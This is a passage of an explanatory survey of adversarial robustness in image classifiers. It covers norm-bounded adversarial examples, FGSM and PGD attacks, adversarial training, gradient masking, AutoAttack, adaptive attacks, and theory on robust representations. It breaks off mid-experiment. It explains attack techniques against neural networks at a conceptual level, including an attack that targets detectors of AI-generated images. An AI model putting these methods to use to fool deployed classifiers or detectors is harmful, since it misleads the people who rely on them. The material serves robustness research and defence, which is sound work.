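# Learning Robust Representations for Adversarial Robustness, and the Trade-off with Accuracy

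## What are adversarial examples, and how are accuracy and robustness measured?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". The most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which learn by adjusting millions of numerical weights until their labels match the ones people gave to a large set of training pictures. Such a network can label ordinary photographs almost perfectly and still mislabel one that someone has altered by an amount too small to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving the right label despite such alterations.

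Much of the research on robustness concerns the representation, the vector of internal features that a network computes from an image before it assigns a label. If small changes to the image left that vector nearly unchanged, a robust classifier should be easier to build on top of it. Much of the remaining research concerns the robustness–accuracy trade-off, so called because networks that resist attack have usually been less accurate on unaltered images.

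Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that hardly perceptible changes to a picture could cause errors in a deep network, and that the same changes could cause errors in a second network trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for these errors and an attack that needed little computation. Most later work builds on the attack and training method that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) presented in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

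### How small is small?

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), scaled here from 0 to 1. Let x be the picture, y its correct label and δ the change an attacker makes. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y while δ stays within a limit fixed beforehand, called the perturbation budget, ε.

An attacker's budget is a limit on the size of δ, measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker may change every number, but none by more than 8 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale of an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

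Most experiments use one of three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, sets the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR. A CIFAR picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, is about 2.3/255 per number. Results under the two norms are therefore not comparable.

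Researchers choose these budgets so that no permitted change should alter what the picture really shows. The budgets are a narrow convention, since a real attacker might rotate a picture or put a sticker on a road sign. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real threats poorly. They defend the limits because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. However, a model that withstands every change within the limits may still fail against a realistic attacker.

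Standard accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of unmodified test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which no change within the budget produces a wrong label. Since making no change is also within the budget, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under a particular attack. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. Certification methods, which prove that no attack can succeed on a given picture, give a lower bound, often far below the true value.

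Random testing cannot replace an attack because it can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### Encoder and head

The classifier f can be split into two parts, f(x) = h(g(x)). The encoder g maps the picture to its representation, and the head h maps the representation to a label. The head is often a single linear layer with a weight vector w_c for each class c. It computes a score, or logit, z_c = w_c · g(x) for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) points out that in ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, the head computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from a representation of 512 numbers. An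 attacker who changes x to x + δ can affect the head's output only through the resulting shift in the representation, g(x + δ) − g(x).

### Why many tiny changes add up

A toy classifier with no hidden layers shows how a 3% change in brightness can change a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog". Its score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR picture, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". The budget is ε = 8/255, about 0.0314.

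To raise the score, the attacker adds ε to each number that has a positive weight and subtracts ε from the others. To lower the score, the attacker does the reverse. Each change moves the score by only 0.0314 × 0.01, or roughly 0.00031, but all 3,072 changes move it in the same direction, for a total of about 0.96. If a coin toss decided the direction of each change instead, the changes would mostly cancel. The typical total would grow only with the square root of their number, to 0.00031 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The attack can therefore take a picture's score from +0.5 to −0.46, while random noise of the same size would barely change it.

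Goodfellow and colleagues give the general case. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst perturbation changes the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. In the toy case, the worst perturbation changes the score √n times as much as typical noise does, or about 55 times as much for a CIFAR image and 388 times for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image.

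Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear over short distances for small changes to add up in the same way. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that would be optimal if the network were linear. The attack uses the gradient of the loss. The loss measures how badly the output fits the correct label, and is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives that label. The gradient is how fast the loss rises as each input number rises. The attack takes a single step, moving every input number by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a generous ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86% to 90%, but training on images produced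 by the attack reduced the error to 17.9%.

That is good evidence that direction matters far more than size, but it doesn't explain why training produces such exploitable weights.

### Projected gradient descent

A single step is a crude search because the gradient changes along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. It assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and can compute gradients. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD runs as follows.

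1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture at the current point.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull back any number that now lies more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

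In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big).$$

For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ back to length ε whenever it grows longer. Testers often repeat the run from several random starting points and count the model as not robust on a picture if any run succeeds. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps and three starting points.

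Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. Because the runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for the networks they trained but badly for many others.

### Adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training, in the form Mądry and colleagues gave it, makes small the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

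$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Each training step takes a small batch of pictures, runs PGD on each one against the current network, and computes the loss on the perturbed pictures with their original, correct labels. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss. The perturbed pictures are discarded, since the network has changed slightly and the next batch needs new attacks. Danskin's theorem justifies treating δ as fixed while the weights change. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but the loss still fell steadily in training.

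For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Each step requires its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training takes about eight times as much computation as usual. When they instead trained with the faster one-step method at large ε, the network fitted that method's narrow range of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean test pictures correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture with standard training. For the same budget, its robust accuracy fell from 56.1% under the one-step attack to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

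### Gradient masking, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

PGD follows the gradient, so it fails when a defence makes the gradient useless, even though adversarial examples are as plentiful as before. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen by accident. When a network gives the correct label a probability very near 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is almost zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the network's scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing any predicted label.

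Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these used steps that cannot be differentiated, some added randomness, and some ran computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training was among the methods that showed no masking.

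They also listed signs that an attack is weak: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the gradients beats one with access, or an attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed. In any of these cases, the reported robustness is probably an artefact of the test.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to keep defenders from having to choose which attacks to test against. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are forms of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these raises the cross-entropy. The other raises a loss that divides the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest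 and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It lowered the reported robust accuracy of all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy against the version of PGD that uses cross-entropy loss, but 0% against the version whose loss is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The public version of Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 44.04%, not far below the figure they reported.

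AutoAttack is still the common test. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a paper on adversarial training that uses less compute, applies it to the full test set at ε = 8/255. Two of AutoAttack's components, FAB and Square Attack, found no adversarial examples that its two forms of PGD had missed, as one would expect if the gradients were reliable for finding attacks.

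A fixed test always misses the same weaknesses. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, after studying how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they examined, though the inventors of nearly all of them had already run adaptive tests. One defence kept only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the loss jump so erratically that its gradient is accurate only over tiny distances. Its inventors claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each picture, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

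Even AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of an unusual design. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) studied a network that takes in several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack but 54.0% under a plain PGD attack with 500 steps. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when the perturbations were crafted on a copy that simply averaged the predictions and then applied to the real defence. Averaging the gradient over the random noise, taking more steps and changing the loss lowered it to about 11%. The test used only 100 pictures, so each figure may be off by a few points, but that is too little to explain a drop of about 50 points. RobustBench excludes randomised models because AutoAttack can overestimate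 their robustness.

Attacks can also contain errors. A bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, found by the inventor of the defence, let the perturbations grow to as much as ten times the permitted size. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered pictures to disk and used a separate script to run the original defence on them.

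## Can any classifier be robust if the representation beneath it is fragile?

An attacker who may change a picture x by at most ε can move its representation g(x) only to points in the set R(x) = {g(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}. Whether a robust head can exist depends on whether these sets overlap for different pictures.

1. The head receives only the representation, so it gives the same answer at a given point no matter which picture led there.
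2. Suppose that R(x) for a cat picture and R(x′) for a dog picture share a point z. If the head labels z "cat", the attacker alters the dog picture until its representation is z. If the head labels z "dog", the attacker does the same to the cat picture.
3. At least one of the two pictures therefore fails, whatever the head is and however long anyone trains it.
4. If every set is small and the sets of different classes lie well apart, a simple head is enough. Suppose that R(x) extends no further than r from g(x). The attacker can then cut a linear head's lead for the correct class y over another class c by at most r‖w_y − w_c‖, so the label stands if the lead was larger than that.

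Small sets make step 4 easy, but a head can sometimes be robust without them. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) considers an attacker who can move a representation any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. If the classes are well separated in a high-dimensional space, this subspace rarely passes near another class. A head that abstains when no training example is nearby will then give few wrong labels.

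### Finding collisions

Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, use the overlap argument to calculate the lowest loss that any head could reach on a given encoder. They draw a graph with one node for each picture, and link two pictures of different classes if permitted changes can give both the same representation. A head that outputs probabilities cannot give the correct class more than 50% for both linked pictures, because the two probabilities add up to at most 1. If the head must choose one label, the fewest possible errors is the smallest number of pictures whose removal would leave no links. For example, if the only links are between one dog picture and ten cat pictures, the minimum is one error, because removing the dog picture removes all ten links.

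An encoder can create collisions by giving two pictures the same output when the attacker's budget is too small to make the pictures themselves identical. For example, a simple encoder might take two numbers and only replace negative ones with zero, an operation called a ReLU that most image networks apply after each layer. The inputs (1, 4) and (9, −5) are about 12.04 apart, so without the encoder an attacker needs a budget of 6.02 to bring both to the midpoint. With the encoder, a budget of 5 is enough, because the attacker can move (1, 4) to (4, 0) and (9, −5) to (4, −5), and the encoder maps both to (4, 0). A linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs has a similar effect, because it discards some directions and the attacker no longer has to close the gap along them.

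Bhagoji and colleagues applied the calculation to small networks that tell two classes of MNIST digits apart, with layers of 300 and 200 units. The lowest achievable loss rose sharply at the first linear layer, which reduces 784 pixels to 300 numbers, and rose again at the ReLU after it. Narrower layers raised the loss further. A convolutional layer, which produced more numbers than it took in, did not raise it. Adversarially trained encoders allowed a lower loss than standard ones. The search can miss collisions, so the true minimum may be higher. The search is also too slow for the networks people use on ImageNet.

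For larger networks the evidence is less exact but more striking. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a source picture to bring its representation as close as possible to that of an unrelated "guide" picture. They allowed changes of up to 10/255 and worked on a late layer of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. In 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered picture its source's label, and in 95% it gave the guide's label. For 71% of pairs, the altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the representations of other pictures. Only 8% of altered pictures had representations closer to their source's than is typical for two pictures of the source's class.

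These representations were almost identical, but not exactly so. A head could in principle separate two representations this close, but only by changing its output over a very short distance, which an attacker could then exploit.

Because the damage happens in the encoder, the attacker may not need to know the head. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) covers 20,000 combinations of encoder, training method, dataset and attack. An attack that used only the shared encoder did better than attacks with no access to the model and came close to attacks with full knowledge of it. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on detectors of AI-generated images. The attacker trains a substitute head on the frozen encoder and runs PGD against the resulting model.

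### Robust features from a graph

If the encoder matters this much, one could look for robust features first and leave the labels until later. Garg, Sharan and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018). They hoped that combining robust features with a classifier whose output changes only gradually with its input would give a robust model with less computation than adversarial training.

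They define a feature as a function f that assigns one number to each picture. It is robust if, for all but a small share γ of pictures, no change within the budget moves that number by η or more:

$$\Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' :\ \mathrm{dist}(x,x')\le\varepsilon \ \text{and}\ |f(x)-f(x')|\ge\eta\big]\le\gamma .$$

A constant feature would pass this test but be useless, so Garg and colleagues also require the feature to vary across the dataset. After the average is subtracted from its values, their squares must add up to 1.

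Such a feature can be built by linking every two pictures that lie within a distance T of each other, then giving each picture i a number v_i so that linked pictures get similar numbers. These numbers minimise the sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all links, subject to the variance requirement. The solution is the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the links.

Suppose the data form two clusters, with pictures in the same cluster at most 4ε apart and pictures in different clusters at least 10ε apart. With T = 6ε, all pictures in the same cluster are linked to each other, and no links run between clusters. An attacker who moves every picture by ε can increase distances within a cluster to at most 6ε and reduce distances between clusters to no less than 8ε, so the links don't change. The feature takes one value on each cluster, and the attacker cannot change those values.

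Real data are less tidy, and for them Garg and colleagues prove that moving every picture by up to ε shifts the whole vector of feature values by at most

$$2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^{+}-\lambda_2^{-}}{\lambda_3^{-}-\lambda_2^{-}}}$$

apart from a possible change of sign. Here λ₂ and λ₃ are the second and third smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian. The plus marks a graph with the threshold loosened by 2ε, and the minus marks one with it tightened by 2ε. The bound is small when the data have one clear division and few pairs of pictures lie near the threshold.

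Garg and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If some function of the data is robust at budget ε, their spectral feature is robust at ε/6, with a loss of quality that depends on the graph. A bad enough result for the spectral feature would therefore show that no robust feature exists, and hence no robust classifier. They concede that a meaningful bound would often require an extremely large dataset.

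Their experiments were a proof of concept. On MNIST, a linear head on 20 such features did better than a small adversarially trained network at larger perturbations. But they generated the perturbations against that network and reused them on their own model, because computing gradients through the graph took too much computation. The result is therefore little evidence of how the model would do against an attacker who targets the graph. They also computed their bound for all 45 pairs of digits and compared it with the errors of adversarially trained networks under attack. The correlation was 0.52 after they removed one outlier, which at most suggests a relationship.

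### A limit for every head

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, wanted a measure of fragility that did not depend on the scale of the features. They objected that under Garg and colleagues' definition, dividing a feature by a large constant makes it look more robust. The variance requirement prevents this when robustness is defined over a whole dataset, but not when it is defined for a single picture.

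Their measure uses mutual information, I(X; Z), which is how much knowing Z reduces one's uncertainty about X. It is zero if the two are unrelated. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and learning which of ten equally likely labels is correct is worth ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Multiplying every feature by a constant leaves the mutual information unchanged. The representation vulnerability of an encoder is the largest amount of information that an attacker can remove:

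$$\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g)=\sup_{X'}\big[\,I(X;g(X))-I(X';g(X'))\,\big],$$

where X is a random picture and X′ runs over every way of moving each picture by at most ε.

Subtracting the vulnerability from the ordinary information leaves the worst-case information, I_worst. Zhu and colleagues prove that for K equally common classes, every head h on the encoder g satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy of } h\circ g \;\le\; \frac{I_{\text{worst}}+\ln 2}{\ln K}.$$

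In the proof, the true label gives rise to a picture, the attacker alters it, the encoder turns the altered picture into a representation, and the head predicts a label from that representation. No step can restore information that an earlier step has lost, so the prediction holds no more information about the true label than the representation holds about the altered picture. By Fano's inequality, this bound on information also limits how often the prediction can be right. The attacker picks the alteration that makes this limit lowest. The argument doesn't depend on the head, so the same limit applies to every head.

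For CIFAR-10, ln K is 2.30 and ln 2 is 0.69. Among the networks that Zhu and colleagues measured, an adversarially trained DenseNet121 had the highest worst-case information, 1.08 nats. This limits robust accuracy to (1.08 + 0.69) / 2.30, or 77%. An encoder needs at least 1.61 nats for the limit to reach 100%, where it no longer constrains accuracy. The limit is loose when the encoder carries little information. With zero nats it is still 30%, although random guessing among ten classes gets 10%.

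The adversarially trained networks scored about 50% under PGD, against limits of about 75%. Standard networks scored near zero, against limits of about 30%. Zhu and colleagues call the bound reasonably tight, but gaps of 25 to 30 points are large for that description. Across several architectures, though, the networks with less vulnerable representations tended to lose less accuracy under attack.

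### Training for worst-case information

The theorem suggests a training objective, which is to choose the encoder whose information is highest after the attacker has done the most damage:

$$\max_{g}\ \min_{X'}\ I(X';g(X')).$$

It resembles adversarial training with information in place of the classification loss, so it needs no labels. Nobody can compute the information directly from a sample of pictures, and Zhu and colleagues estimate it with an auxiliary network T. This network takes a picture and a representation and returns a high score if they belong together. The estimate is the largest value that training T can achieve for

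$$\mathbb{E}\big[T(x,g(x))\big]-\ln\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{T(x,g(\tilde{x}))}\big],$$

where x̃ is a picture drawn independently of x. At each training step, PGD alters the pictures to lower this value, and then the encoder and T adjust their weights to raise it.

On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues trained a small encoder with 64 outputs in this way, and a second with the same architecture to maximise ordinary information. They then used labels to train heads on each encoder, some on unmodified pictures and others adversarially. Each head was either a single linear layer or a two-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), which can produce curved boundaries. The table gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, in per cent.

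| Encoder | Head training | MLP head | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no labels | Standard | 58.8 / 0.2 | 47.0 / 0.2 |
| Standard, no labels | Adversarial | 29.8 / 15.1 | 22.8 / 10.3 |
| Robust, no labels | Standard | 62.5 / 14.1 | 50.3 / 11.0 |
| Robust, no labels | Adversarial | 52.3 / 31.5 | 43.6 / 25.2 |
| Whole network, with labels | Adversarial | 70.7 / 40.5 | 72.4 / 40.0 |

Adversarial training of the head on the fragile encoder raised robust accuracy by 15 points but halved standard accuracy. The same training on the robust encoder gave twice the robust accuracy and left standard accuracy above 50%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the head on the fragile encoder scored 19.6% with and without an attack, the same as giving every picture the most common label. The same kind of head on the robust encoder reached 68.3% standard and 40.2% robust accuracy.

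The head matters about as much as the encoder in these figures. With the robust encoder held fixed, switching from standard to adversarial training of the MLP head raised robust accuracy from 14.1% to 31.5%. When Zhu and colleagues instead stopped standard training at the point of highest robust accuracy, it was 27.5%, almost double its value at the end of training. A robust encoder evidently makes a robust head possible, but standard training doesn't reliably produce one.

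Training the whole network with labels still gave the best result by 9 points. On MNIST the gap was much wider, 95.7% against 60.6%. All of these figures come from an attack that is weak by later standards, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower, but the contrast between the encoders is too large for the weak attack to explain.

### How firm is the 77% limit?

The theorem holds, but the number Zhu and colleagues put into it is an estimate, and probably a large underestimate. For a deterministic encoder, the information between picture and representation equals the entropy of the representation. Ten thousand pictures with ten thousand different representations have an entropy of ln 10,000, about 9.2 nats, far above the 1.61 at which the limit disappears. To bring the true figure down to 1.08, an attacker would have to make the representations of thousands of pictures exactly identical.

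The auxiliary network T measures only the information that a network of its size can recover from a finite sample. If T misses some of that information, the estimate is too low and the computed limit is too strict. Using PGD to search for the worst alteration introduces an error in the opposite direction, because a stronger attack might remove more information. Nobody knows the size of either error, so 77% roughly indicates how much usable information survives an attack but is not a proven limit for that network.

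High worst-case information would not guarantee robustness either, because the quantity in the theorem covers the whole picture. An encoder could preserve every detail of the background under attack but lose the animal in front of it, and the limit would still be 100%. Zhu and colleagues show that low vulnerability also ensures a small loss of accuracy under attack, but only for a toy case with data from two Gaussian clouds and an encoder that outputs a single bit.

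### Where does the encoder end?

Zhu and colleagues measured the 1.08 nats at the head's ten logits, so the resulting limit applies to any classifier built on those logits. A different head on the layer before the logits might do better.

A classifier can be split into an encoder and a head at any depth. If the split comes before the first layer, the representation is the image itself, and every weakness belongs to the head. If it comes after the last layer, the representation is the predicted label, and every weakness belongs to the encoder. Moving the split deeper can raise the lowest achievable loss but never reduce it, because any head on a later layer, combined with the layers in between, is also a head on an earlier one. It makes more sense to ask at which depth robustness becomes hard to recover than whether the encoder or the head causes the weakness.

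Experiments that retrain some layers and freeze the rest have had mixed results. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) took adversarially trained CIFAR networks, reset the last layers and retrained them on unmodified images. The networks stayed robust when only the layers above the deep features were retrained, but robustness dropped suddenly when earlier layers were retrained too. This result is more favorable to ordinary heads than the 14.1% in Zhu and colleagues' test. A likely reason is that these networks had been trained with labels, which arranged their features by class, whereas Zhu and colleagues' encoder was trained without labels.

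*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) found that retraining only the first two modules of a robust CIFAR-10 network with standard training removed its robustness but had little effect on standard accuracy. Adversarial training of early layers improved robustness. On ImageNet, the later modules mattered more. However, *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that adversarially updating only the early layers of a CIFAR-10 network lowered both standard and robust accuracy, and that updating later layers did less harm. Both papers found that the choice of layers matters, but their results do not show that robustness resides at a fixed depth.

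*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) places a robustly trained auto-encoder, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it, in front of a large, frozen pre-trained network. On CIFAR-10, this combination reached 79.3% standard accuracy, and 48.0% and 40.3% under two PGD attacks. Adversarially training an encoder without the frozen network gave 65.6%, 28.1% and 25.6%. For the overlap argument, the auto-encoder and the frozen network together count as the encoder, so a fragile network can be part of a robust representation if something ahead of it removes the perturbation. The comparison would be more convincing with attacks designed for the auto-encoder, since purifying a picture before classifying it has often masked gradients.

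### Changing the head alone

Classifier heads trained on the same fixed encoder can differ widely in robustness. *Feature Averaging* (2024) trained only the last two layers of a pre-trained ResNet-18, using either two-class or ten-class labels. With two-class labels, the head learned to respond to an average of the features of several classes. With ten-class labels, it learned a separate response to each class's features and was more robust.

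*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) makes a bolder claim for the head. It compares a linear head on a CIFAR-10 network with a head that picks the class at the smallest Euclidean distance, both without adversarial training. Under a minimal ℓ∞ perturbation, accuracy with the linear head could collapse while the distance-based head kept most of its accuracy. However, the distance-based head was worse at capturing real differences between classes. The robustness result is compatible with the overlap argument, because at a tiny budget the sets R(x) of different classes may not overlap, and the linear head may place its boundaries badly. It gives no reason to expect that a distance-based head would make the same encoder robust at 8/255.

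When encoder and head train together, elaborate heads seem to add little. *QShield* (2026) compares an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with three versions that each have an extra head (an MLP, a Fourier-based layer or a simulated quantum circuit). Standard accuracy was about 81% in every case, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 44.9% to 45.8%. Each extra head's contribution to the scores rose early in training and then fell almost to zero, and removing the head afterwards made no real difference. This is weak evidence that heads are unimportant, because the networks had in effect stopped using the extra heads. But it suggests that adversarial training can make the encoder robust and leave the last step simple.

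*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares training the encoder alone with training everything. A tokenizer is an encoder that turns a picture into a sequence of entries from a fixed list of codes. Adversarial training of the tokenizer and its classifier together, with labels, gave higher standard and robust accuracy on that task than making only the encoder robust without labels. This matches the 9-point gap in Zhu and colleagues' test, although here the two methods also trained with different budgets. (The jointly trained tokenizer did much worse on other tasks, where encoder-only training has its main appeal.)

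*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) claims that an encoder can be robust without any adversarial training. Its encoder is a frozen diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and ordinary heads are trained on the model's internal features. With one setting of the encoder, a linear head had 72% standard accuracy and 49% under 20 steps of PGD. Replacing it with an attention head, which weights different parts of the representation according to the picture, raised standard accuracy to 85% but lowered robust accuracy to 25% on the same features.

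Much of that robustness came from randomness, since extracting the features involves adding random noise to the picture. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) found that robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged its gradient over the noise. Huang, Chen and Lin then fixed the noise so that the encoder always gave the same output for the same picture, and trained a linear head on it. The resulting classifier withstood small perturbations better than a standard network, but was much less robust than an adversarially trained one at the usual perturbation budgets.

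## What makes a learned representation fragile?

Standard training often produces an encoder whose output an attacker can change greatly by altering the input too slightly for a person to notice. Training does not require this sensitivity, since the network only has to label photographs correctly. One explanation is that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label, and a network trained for accuracy comes to depend on them even though a small change can reverse them. A rival explanation is that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features overlap and an attacker can disturb one through the others.

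### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the fragility comes from the data. They work with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that assigns a number to a picture, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

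$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho .$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma ,$$

where Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second even for γ = 0. On average, the attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

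Suppose most cat pictures have a faint striped texture two brightness levels deep, and most dog pictures have the opposite texture. Let the feature f be +1 or −1 depending on the texture, and let it match the label in 90% of pictures. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An attacker who may change each pixel value by eight levels can replace the texture with its opposite, so the feature's worst-case usefulness is −1. Ear shape might match the label in only 80% of pictures, for a usefulness of 0.6, but keep that value under attack. Nothing in standard training favors ear shape over the texture. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

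To test whether real photographs contain such features, they built altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the "robust" version, they trained a network adversarially and kept its encoder g. For each training picture x, they took a different picture at random, adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until its representation was close to g(x), and gave the result the label of x. Any pattern that g does not capture still comes from the random starting picture, so it is unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the standard way, without attacks. For comparison, they also built a version using the encoder of a standard network. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test set in per cent, with ℓ2 budgets for the attacks.

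| Training pictures | Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Rebuilt from a standard encoder | Standard | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Rebuilt from a robust encoder | Standard | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

Changing only the training data gave a standard network some robustness, but adversarial training did better by 34 points at the smaller budget and 49 at the larger one. Part of the gap arises because the rebuilt pictures look unlike real ones. At ε = 0.25, a network trained on rebuilt pictures scored 77% on the pictures it trained on, 62% on rebuilt pictures it had not seen, and 48% on ordinary test pictures.

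### Learning from wrong labels

The better-known experiment uses a training set designed so that a network can learn the right answer only from non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong target class for most pictures. They perturbed each picture, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, to make a standard network predict the target, then labeled the picture with that target. To a person, the pictures look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

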